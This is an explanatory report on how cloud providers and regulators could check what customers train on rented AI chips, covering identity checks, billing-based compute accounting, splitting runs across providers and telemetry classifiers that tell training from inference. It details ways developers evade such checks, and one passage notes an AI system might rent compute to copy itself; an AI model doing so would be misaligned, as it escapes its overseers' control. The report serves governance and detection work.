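# Checking What Customers Build on Rented Compute Without Reading Their Work

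## What compute providers are and what they can see

Compute providers are the companies that supply the chips on which others build and run AI models. They include cloud providers, which rent out the chips, and chip makers, which design and sell them. Most of these chips, known as AI accelerators, are graphics processing units (GPUs). A developer of the largest models needs tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Few companies own that many, so a small number of suppliers can notice who is building what. Researchers and policymakers have therefore proposed that providers check whether their customers follow AI rules. But customers rent chips on the understanding that nobody at the provider will look at their code, data or models.

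Suppose a customer rents 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a cluster, running at 34% of its peak speed, would perform about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computation in a training run) in that time. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that level. Suppose also that the law forbids training on this scale without a licence, and that the customer says it is only using a model it already has to answer users' requests. The provider must check this claim without opening any of the customer's files. Orders of this size are quite possible, since Oracle's *GPU Instances* advertises clusters of up to 131,072 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

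### Who supplies the chips, and on what terms

A cloud provider runs the servers, assigns them to customers and sends the bill. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" for the legal entity, not the building, and they include companies such as Meta that run data centres mainly for their own use. Otherwise a developer with its own data centres could avoid the rules because it would not be anyone's customer.

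The data-centre operator looks after the building, with its power, cooling and physical security. Often this is the cloud provider itself. Where it is only a landlord, it can meter the electricity that goes into a hall and may know little else about what happens there. (The technical literature muddies this by using "operator" for whoever runs the chips, which can mean a cloud provider or an AI developer with its own data centre.)

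A chip maker knows what it sold and to whom. But once a GPU has shipped, the maker cannot see how anyone uses it, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

The regulator owns none of this hardware and depends on what others report or let it measure. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider then confirms the notification before granting access to large-scale compute.

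What a cloud provider can see also depends on what it rents out. In a managed service, the provider runs the software and the customer sends it requests or data. If the service offers ready-made models, the provider knows which one is running because it installed them. Heim and colleagues leave such services aside and discuss rentals that let customers run whatever they like.

Many of those rentals are virtual machines, software-made computers that each use all or part of a physical server. A program beneath them, the hypervisor, divides up the hardware and keeps customers apart. The provider controls the hypervisor and could use it to watch customers, but some providers have deliberately blocked this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that no person or system can log in to its Nitro host servers or read a virtual machine's memory. It makes the same claim about data that customers send to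 a GPU. According to AWS, the virtual machine also has a direct pass-through connection to the GPU, so the driver that reads the GPU's counters normally runs on the customer's side.

With bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole physical server. Oracle describes its bare-metal machines as having no hypervisor, no management agents and no Oracle-installed software; the customer controls everything from the operating system up. The provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues note, and still pays for the electricity, but it can't easily get readings from inside the server without the customer's help. This limitation matters because Heim and colleagues expect the largest AI jobs to run on single-tenant servers, and bare metal is one of the options for those.

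### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Most checks that providers could run start by identifying what kind of job, or workload, is on the machine. An AI model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model to produce predictions. In the backward pass, they calculate how each weight contributed to the error in those predictions. The optimiser update then changes the weights, and the next step begins.

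Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes. Its two phases are prefill, in which the chip processes the user's prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer piece by piece. Kimpson (2026) recorded the two phases separately in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much as inference on the same data. The optimiser update in training probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp found this the most recognisable mark of training.

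Large clusters show further signs of whether a customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues expected big training runs to keep the chips working at a fairly constant rate, produce regular traffic patterns between servers, and exchange little data with the outside internet. Inference typically uses the chips less evenly.

Fine-tuning lies in between. A developer continues training an already trained model on a smaller dataset, to give it a skill or change its behaviour. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) updates far fewer parameters, which shortens the optimiser update and makes the job harder to recognise. A developer can also use gradient accumulation, running several forward and backward passes before each update, so the updates come further apart. Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference more, because the model first generates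 many answers, which is inference, and the developer then trains it on the ones that scored well.

A provider that knows what type of job a customer is running may still not know whether the job is allowed. To apply a limit on the size of training runs, the provider needs to know only the type of job and the amount of computation. But the same executive order also set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a training run on DNA could look much the same from outside as one on English text.

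### Five layers of information

Heim and colleagues sorted what a provider could learn about a customer into five layers. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on conversations with the companies, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. They call a single server a "node" and a group of linked nodes a "cluster".

| Layer | Examples | Did providers already collect it in early 2024? | Can a customer falsify it? |
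|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level readings | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level readings | Use of processor cores and memory bandwidth | Some providers did | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in performance |
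| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No | Depends on how the provider checks |

The billing layer is the most reliable because it describes the provider's own property. A customer that invents a company, a director and an address still cannot use 60,000 chips while the provider's system records 600. But the billing layer shows only the maximum computation the customer could have done, which may have gone to one huge training run, fifty small ones or inference.

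A customer of an honest provider falsifies the two layers of machine readings, or telemetry, by changing the job so that accurate readings mislead, not by forging them. It slows the chips down, pads the run with useless work or mixes training with inference, all of which waste rented time. Heim and colleagues suggested that this waste might deter many customers, since a single large run can cost tens of millions of dollars. That seems right for a company watching its budget, but much less so for a government-backed customer.

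The table's node-level row also covers measurements that vary in availability. Some providers already logged how busy the processor cores were. Counting operations by numerical precision would be more useful, because AI work tends to use lower-precision arithmetic than scientific computing, but providers rarely monitored an individual customer that closely in 2024. The most direct sign of training would be changes to the weights in memory, but Heim and colleagues judged that no provider could yet observe them.

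### Four roles, and the limit of 2024

Heim and colleagues argued that providers could use this information to serve as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks do in combating money laundering. They proposed four roles for providers.

As securers, providers protect buildings, servers and networks so that nobody steals or sabotages a model. As record keepers, they store who rented what and for how long, which most already did for billing. As verifiers, they compare these records with what the customer has declared about its identity, type of workload or use of compute. As enforcers, they can slow a job down, stop it or close the account. Heim and colleagues kept enforcement separate from verification because a provider might act on a police tip without verifying anything itself, and because a failed check might lead to a question or a report rather than a shutdown.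 They did not think providers should pass everything on to the government. A provider could keep its records to itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

They rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, and compute accounting (estimating how much computation a customer used) as feasible. They rated identity checks and recognising large training and inference jobs as "likely feasible". Detailed workload verification means checking, for example, which dataset went into a model, what architecture the model has, or whether the developer ran a required safety test. They concluded that a provider in 2024 could not do this without directly observing the customer's code or data. However, they thought that confidential computing, in which hardware hides a job even from the machine's operator, might one day change this. The limit also affected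 enforcement, since a provider can shut out a customer but cannot block a particular model if it has no way to recognise it.

Even the more hopeful ratings came with a warning that the task gets harder when customers disguise their work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2025) still listed both privacy-preserving workload classification and classification that withstands deliberate evasion as unsolved problems. Much of the later research tries to get past the 2024 limit, either by extracting more information from the outer layers or by letting customers prove facts about their code and data without revealing the code or data.

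### Two adversaries

Any result in this field depends on who is assumed to be evading detection. Rahman and Tajdari describe two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and wants to pass off training as something else. The tenant controls its own programs, while the provider controls the host operating system, the hypervisor and the hardware. The second is a hardware operator, who owns or runs the machines and wants to hide training from an outside regulator. The operator controls all the software, including whatever takes the measurements.

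A provider checking a tenant can trust its own measurements, though the tenant may have disguised the job. A regulator checking the hardware operator cannot assume the measurements are real. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that software under the operator's control reads the chip's counters, so the operator could make the numbers up, or record them during a permitted job and replay them while a hidden one runs. No improvement to the classifier, the program that sorts readings into training and other work, would expose that.

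Rahman and Tajdari argue that evasion strategies carry over reasonably well from one evader to the other, because a backward pass takes energy whoever runs it. This holds for the chip but not for the file of numbers that reaches the regulator, so they make their results for the hardware operator conditional on chips that prevent their owner from switching off the counters, altering the values or feeding in synthetic ones.

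Other researchers assume less trust. Kimpson gives the verifier its own current probe, clamped to the GPU's power supply where the operator cannot touch it, and treats the operator's declaration as a claim to test. Monfared and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. They send the GPU computing puzzles and time the answers, reasoning that a chip busy with other work will respond more slowly.

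The type of rental can move a customer from the first category towards the second. Rahman and Tajdari consider a tenant who does not control the host operating system, which fits a virtual machine. On a bare-metal server like Oracle's, the tenant controls the operating system and could tamper with readings taken from it, much as an owner could. An honest provider would then have to rely on its bills, network equipment and power meters. A chip maker is worse off, because after a sale the buyer normally controls the machine and everything that runs on it.

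Sometimes the provider and the developer are the same company. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and Heim and colleagues also noted close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. Both sides profit from rapid progress, which gives them an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. For these cases, Heim and colleagues proposed outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, where necessary, direct inspection by the regulator, rather than relying on the provider's word.

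## Checking prohibitions with identity and billing records

To check a prohibition, a provider has to restate it in terms of records it can see. A law against unlicensed training above 10²⁶ FLOP applies to a customer's project, but the provider sees a name, an invoice and some meter readings. How well those records can reveal a violation depends on which fact makes the activity illegal.

| What the rule turns on | Example | What identity and billing records can settle |
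|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | No large rentals to companies headquartered in China | The whole question, if the customer's stated identity is true |
| How much compute it uses | No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence | Whether the customer had enough chips for long enough |
| What kind of job it runs | Inference allowed, training forbidden | Little, though a very large order makes training more likely |
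| What data or model is involved | Special reporting for models trained mainly on DNA sequences | Nothing |
| What the result is for | No models for weapons programmes | Nothing beyond what the customer's identity suggests |

Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s for 30 days. If its parent company is in Shanghai, the provider can apply a rule about Chinese companies using only the customer file. The bill is enough to apply the computation limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because 500 H100s running at full speed for a month would perform little more than 1% of that, whatever software the customer loaded.

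If this customer were instead training a model on DNA sequences, its invoice would look the same. Knowing that the customer was a biotechnology company might prompt a question, but biotechnology companies also train models on English text.

A customer's purpose is even harder to check. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, published guidance on chips used for AI training. BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A model that predicts how toxic a molecule is could help a drug company or a weapons programme, and its code might be the same in both cases, so a provider might not be able to tell which it was helping even if it read every file on the machine.

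Identity and billing records can only partly show what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues suggest that an order for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network makes large-scale training much more likely. But a popular chatbot may need the same hardware for inference, so the provider would have to check readings from the machines to tell the two apart.

### What the law requires of providers

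US and EU rules on advanced AI apply mostly to developers. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the EU requires cloud providers in general to find out what their customers are building.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required identity checks by companies that rent out computing infrastructure, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, providers would have had to run a customer identification programme, verify foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers ran such a programme too. They would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

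Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, called for the identity checks. The second, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added the duties on resellers and AI training. That order, which also set the 10²⁶ reporting level, has since been rescinded. The rescission removed the basis for the added duties but did not affect the 2021 order. Even so, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still described the rule as not enacted in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

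This history weakens one argument for relying on providers. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the 2023 order demonstrated that cloud-provider reporting is operationally feasible. But the order's provider requirements depended on the Commerce rule, so at most, the order showed that officials could draft such a rule.

For years, export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their rental. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip without a licence could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

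Congress has tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it already regulates their export, with licences and penalties. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and at the end of July Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that the Senate version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

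BIS acted without the new statute by controlling the chips instead of the rental. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargo that includes China.

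"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the new threshold is about 760 chips. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

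BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. This is the closest US law comes to requiring compute providers to know their customers. But the duty is limited to export control and concerns overseas data centres, so it would not oblige a US provider to ask whether an American customer was training a model that needed a licence.

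The rule depends mainly on identity and quantity, so a provider can do much of the checking from its records. But BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each visitor sees. To rely on this exemption, a provider has to know what kind of job the chips are running, which customer and billing records don't show.

Broader proposals in Congress focus on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

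The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which can mislead readers looking for duties on cloud companies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari points out that the regulator relies on the developer's own figure for the computation, without an independent technical check. According to Heim and colleagues, operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, installed power and data traffic, but those figures cover the whole building and aren't broken down by tenant.

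### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must verify who their clients are before moving money for them, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same for companies that rent out AI chips. Their scheme would apply only to customers who used more computation than a set threshold. Providers would gather information on these customers, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

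The check begins with information the provider often already has, such as a legal name, an identity document, a tax number and bank details. For a company, the provider then traces ownership through the shareholders to the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the company. The provider compares the names with official lists such as the US Entity List, which identifies organisations subject to special export restrictions. Ansari adds key personnel and the customer's stated purpose to the information a provider would collect. The provider can later compare the stated purpose with what the machines do.

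These checks don't expose the customer's code, data or model, but they do reveal investors, managers and business plans, which a start-up working in secret may be almost as reluctant to share.

Restricting the scheme to very large customers keeps this cost down and allows the provider to be thorough. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. A provider could afford that for a handful of customers spending tens of millions of dollars, but hardly for everyone renting a server. The 2024 proposal would instead have required checks on all foreign customers. Heim and colleagues cite a US government advisory committee, which objected that this would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

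Egan and Heim see one advantage in controlling rented compute rather than chip shipments, which is that a provider can cut off a tenant at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. They argue against a total ban on Chinese customers partly for this reason and partly because a ban might drive those customers to build or rent elsewhere, out of sight. They also raise the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computing power to copy itself. Requiring a legal entity behind every large account would make that harder.

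A determined customer can still get past the check using only genuine documents. For example, a Chinese developer could set up an offshore holding company that owns a new company in Singapore with a local director and a local bank account. The provider would see a Singaporean customer. To find the real owner, it would have to trace ownership through the offshore register, and if a trusted associate holds the shares on the developer's behalf, there may be no document linking the developer to the shares. BIS evidently takes this kind of route seriously, because the November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

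Identity records can also miss companies that rent through resellers. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and sublets them to 50 companies, the cloud provider's records list only the reseller. The 2024 proposal would have required US providers to ensure that foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, but the providers would still have relied on records compiled by businesses that earn money from each customer they accept.

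A customer with a clean record may also be working for somebody else. The November rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so it applies to a contractor training a model on that company's behalf, but the identity documents will describe only the contractor.

A deceived provider's liability depends on the standard of proof. The BIS rule applies where a party has "knowledge", which under US export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, even if the party deliberately avoids finding out. A provider that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies is in a much better position than one that saw a month-old company order 5,000 chips and asked nothing. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to investigate, but it doesn't help them detect a convincing deception.

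### Compute accounting

The bill is much harder to disguise than the customer, and it supplies most of what a provider needs for compute accounting. The formula is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

The peak rate is the manufacturer's figure for the chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the job achieves, and it is always well below 100% in a large training run because chips wait for data and for one another. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the usual peak figure is 989 teraFLOP per second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations. At 34% utilisation, one chip running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) performs

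9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 H100s, assuming the same utilisation and the same 90 days, but they do not state the peak rate they used. Their estimate would be right if each chip had a peak of about 630 teraFLOP per second, which is too low for a standard H100. At 989 teraFLOP per second, a customer renting 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and would pass the limit after 57 days. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss a customer with 45,000, who could exceed the limit two weeks before the 90 days ended.

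The answer depends even more on the assumptions. An H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers can do part of their training with 8-bit numbers.

| Peak rate assumed for each H100 | Utilisation assumed | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 989 teraFLOP/s (16-bit) | 34% | 38,000 |
| 989 teraFLOP/s (16-bit) | 100% | 13,000 |
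| 1,979 teraFLOP/s (8-bit) | 34% | 19,000 |
| 1,979 teraFLOP/s (8-bit) | 100% | 6,500 |

Which row to use depends on what the provider wants to establish. To estimate what a customer probably did, 34% utilisation is a reasonable starting point. To show that a customer cannot have broken the rule, the provider should take the highest peak rate and assume full utilisation, which gives an upper bound however efficient the customer's code is. Anyone with fewer than 6,500 H100s for 90 days stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP on that provider's machines, and the provider can clear them from billing records alone.

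Such a bound clears nearly every customer. Heim and colleagues expected that only a small number of customers at any provider would have access to enough hardware to train a frontier model. For the rest, the check takes almost no work and reveals nothing new to the provider. A lower legal limit would clear fewer customers. At the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cautious assumptions clear only customers with fewer than 650 H100s over 90 days.

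The provider also has to choose the period over which it adds up a customer's use. If it counts indefinitely, it will eventually flag every long-standing client. A customer running 1,000 H100s at the full 16-bit rate could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three years without ever running a large training job. A moving window somewhat longer than a plausible training run avoids most of these false alarms. A developer could evade it by spreading one run over a longer time, though the model would be growing out of date as it trained.

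Billing records show that a customer above the bound could have broken the rule, but not whether it did. The 60,000-chip customer could have performed 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at the full 16-bit rate. To stay below 10²⁶, it would have to average less than 22% utilisation. An inference service with quiet nights could average that little, but a badly run training job might too. Even a total far above the limit would not prove a violation, since the rule applies to a single training run.

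Providers can narrow the estimate by replacing assumptions with measurements. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical budget, calculated from the hardware and the hours, from an empirical one based on chip counters, memory traffic or power consumption. If a provider can see from network records that two groups of servers cannot exchange data, the groups are probably not working on the same model, and the provider can count them separately. The empirical figure is still an upper bound on any one job, because the provider does not know how many of the measured operations belonged to that job.

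Identity and billing records cover only the provider's own chips, not machines the customer owns or rents elsewhere. Ansari identifies this as the main weakness of billing records.

### Splitting a run among providers

Criminals sometimes avoid a bank's reporting limit by dividing a large cash deposit into several small ones, which investigators call structuring. AI developers could do the same with a training run. If each provider reports only customers that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP on its own machines, a developer that needs 38,000 H100s for 90 days to reach that total could avoid being reported by dividing the run among several providers.

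The developer could split the training across three providers, spending 30 days at each and copying the model's weights from one to the next. Each provider would record a third of the total computation and report nothing. But each would also see one customer using 38,000 chips at once, which is the rate of a full-sized run. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A provider could then calculate that this customer would cross the limit if it kept the same hardware for 90 days.

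A threshold on computing rate has to be low enough to cover clusters that can complete the training runs of concern. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if they also had fast internal networks. That is about 101,000 H100s at 989 teraFLOP per second each. In 90 days, a cluster of 38,000 H100s could have completed a training run that had to be reported, even though the cluster itself was below the reporting threshold.

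Running the three parts at the same time also defeats the rate check. The developer rents about 12,700 chips from each provider for the whole 90 days. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites periodically combine their updates. Each provider then records a third of the computation at a third of the rate.

Splitting a training run used to require very fast connections, because the copies of the model had to exchange updates after every training step. Newer methods let the copies run for much longer between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronised once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the interval further to hide any regular pattern. Synchronising less often causes some loss of training quality, so the simulator released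 with *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates a quality-adjusted total alongside the raw one. A developer who splits a run may have to buy more computation for the same model, but one intent on avoiding a licence may accept that.

One response is to flag customers well below the legal limit. Ansari describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. If every provider looked more closely at customers using a tenth of the limit, a developer trying to exceed the limit unnoticed would need more than ten providers, each with thousands of spare chips. A lower threshold would also flag more customers. In the 90-day example, a tenth of the limit is about 3,800 H100s, and many companies that rent that many chips will have no intention of training a frontier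 model.

The other response is to pool records. If all three providers sent their totals to a regulator or a shared clearing house, it could add them up and find the full 10²⁶ FLOP. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on how providers could share such information without breaching competition law, which normally discourages rivals from sharing information about customers. Heim and colleagues wanted the reports in a standard form so that they could be added up, and suggested ways to share them that would protect customers' privacy.

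Pooling works only if the records carry the same name. A developer that rents through three seemingly unrelated shell companies appears as three modest customers, and its total is not checked against the limit unless someone discovers the common owner. So even though billing records are hard to falsify, the check depends on identity records, which are easy to falsify.

The November export rule has a similar weak point. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds together the computing power a customer can use at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads over a network. Under that wording, a Chinese company renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres would seem to stay below the threshold at each one. It would need more than 50 such sites to assemble the 38,000 chips in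 the example, but only a few to train a much smaller model.

Researchers disagree about whether network traffic could reveal the connection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that a provider might notice how much data a cluster sends out and to which internet addresses, but warns that this would be hard unless providers shared information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates internet monitoring as probably ineffective because a capable developer can evade it too easily. It considers other measures more promising, including tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence work. The pessimistic view seems the safer assumption when dealing with a well-funded adversary, who can route traffic through intermediaries and send updates at irregular times.

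Seferis and Fist give the most optimistic assessment in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2025). They examined how a developer might split or modify its work, derived a detection method from assumptions about what cloud providers can realistically observe, and concluded that it could efficiently catch the evasion scenarios they analysed. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that this conclusion relies on each provider correctly recognising training on its own chips. Companies have ordinary reasons to rent from several clouds, such as price or protection against outages, so a large combined total is weak evidence by itself. If the developer can make its share of the run at each provider look like inference, the pooled records will look like those of a company serving many users through several clouds.

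## Telling training from other work with machine telemetry

A GPU behaves differently when it trains a model than when it runs one, so a provider can recognise training on its own machines by reading the GPUs' built-in counters. This is the least intrusive way to do so.

### Why training leaves a different trace

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts the operations in one layer. When N tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) pass through a layer with P inputs and M outputs, the forward pass takes 2NPM operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. The backward pass takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes 6NPM operations, three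 times as many as inference, which needs only the forward pass.

Over a whole model, training takes about six operations per weight per token, and inference takes about two. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 420 billion operations per token in training and 140 billion in inference. This three-to-one ratio is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at three times the forward pass for some networks trained in small batches, which would mean training takes four times as many operations as inference.

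A provider cannot measure this ratio directly, because it does not know how many tokens the customer processed. A busy chip may perform a similar number of operations per second whether or not it is training, but process fewer tokens when it is. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the customer can spread the extra energy used by training over time but cannot avoid it. The provider can use this to test for training only if it has a separate token count, such as the number an inference company billed to its own users. Otherwise the provider has to look at how the readings change over time.

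A training job repeats the same step thousands of times on batches of similar size, with a pause in the heavy arithmetic whenever it updates the weights. Inference also has phases, but their timing depends on users' requests. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded a small Llama model running on an AMD chip. The model spent about one second on prefill, which is heavy on arithmetic, and about two on decode, which is limited by memory. A popular service handles many requests of different lengths at once, and fewer at night.

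Chips that train a model together also have to communicate at every step. If each chip holds a full copy of the model, the chips average their results before every update. Larger models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the weights among many. Each chip then collects the weights it needs for a layer and later sends back its part of the correction. This produces bursts of traffic in a regular order.

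*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes how large training runs make thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power together, enough to move a site's demand by megawatts. The paper also cites measurements from cloud data centres in which, at peak, training left about 3% of the rated power unused and inference left about 21%.

### How a classifier turns readings into a verdict

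Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier on the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), a standard software interface for reading a GPU's condition. Once a second, they recorded nine counters:

- how busy the processor and the memory were (two counters)
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two counters)
- data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server (two counters)

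Every Nvidia data-centre GPU of the past decade has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the customer's job. The power reading is accurate to within about 5%, according to Nvidia documentation that Vercellino and colleagues cite. None of the counters contains the customer's code or data, though that doesn't settle whether they are private.

The software then cuts the readings into windows. In the main experiment, each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every 15 seconds. A window contains about 30 readings from each of nine counters, or about 270 numbers. The software condenses these into 166 features, which are summary figures chosen to help distinguish types of job.

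Most of the features are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and highest value. The software calculates 13 of these for each counter. Another 15 features measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. If a job's power draw rises and falls every five seconds, for example, the signal will closely match itself five seconds earlier. The remaining features include the share of time the chip was idle, the ratio of power to activity, and how quickly memory use levelled off after the job began.

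A random forest then sorts the windows. It combines the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. Each tree learns its tests from a different random sample of labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees and split the decision into two stages. The first forest separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest uses the shape and rhythm of the signals and leaves out absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which stops it from memorising how much power a particular chip or model uses.

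The forest outputs a probability that the window shows training. Somebody has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm, and can change it without rebuilding the classifier. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to accuse paying customers would set the threshold higher.

A simpler rule would not work. Engineers often describe a job by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Training tends to fall within a certain range, but so did 101 of the 286 non-training configurations that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100. Prefill for a language model matched training almost exactly. The same problem appears in the comparison of methods. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy, while the random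 forest reached 98.2%.

### What the tests found

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised as something else. The results depend heavily on how closely the test data resembled the classifier's training data.

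| What was new to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the individual run | 98.2% accuracy |
| An ordinary program | 97.6% accuracy on average |
| The GPU model | 99.4% to 100% accuracy |
| A disguise by an evader without access to the classifier | 95.2% accuracy on average |
| A disguise, including evaders who had studied the classifier | 92.2% accuracy on average |
| A disguise for training on several GPUs | At least 99.6% detected |
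| A disguise by an evader who had studied the classifier | 43% to 87% detected |

The classifier, which was 98.2% accurate overall, caught 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly called 3.06% of other work training (its false-alarm rate). That false-alarm rate can produce more false accusations than true ones if few customers break the rule. Accuracy was still 98.15% with only five seconds of readings, and longer windows improved it by less than one percentage point.

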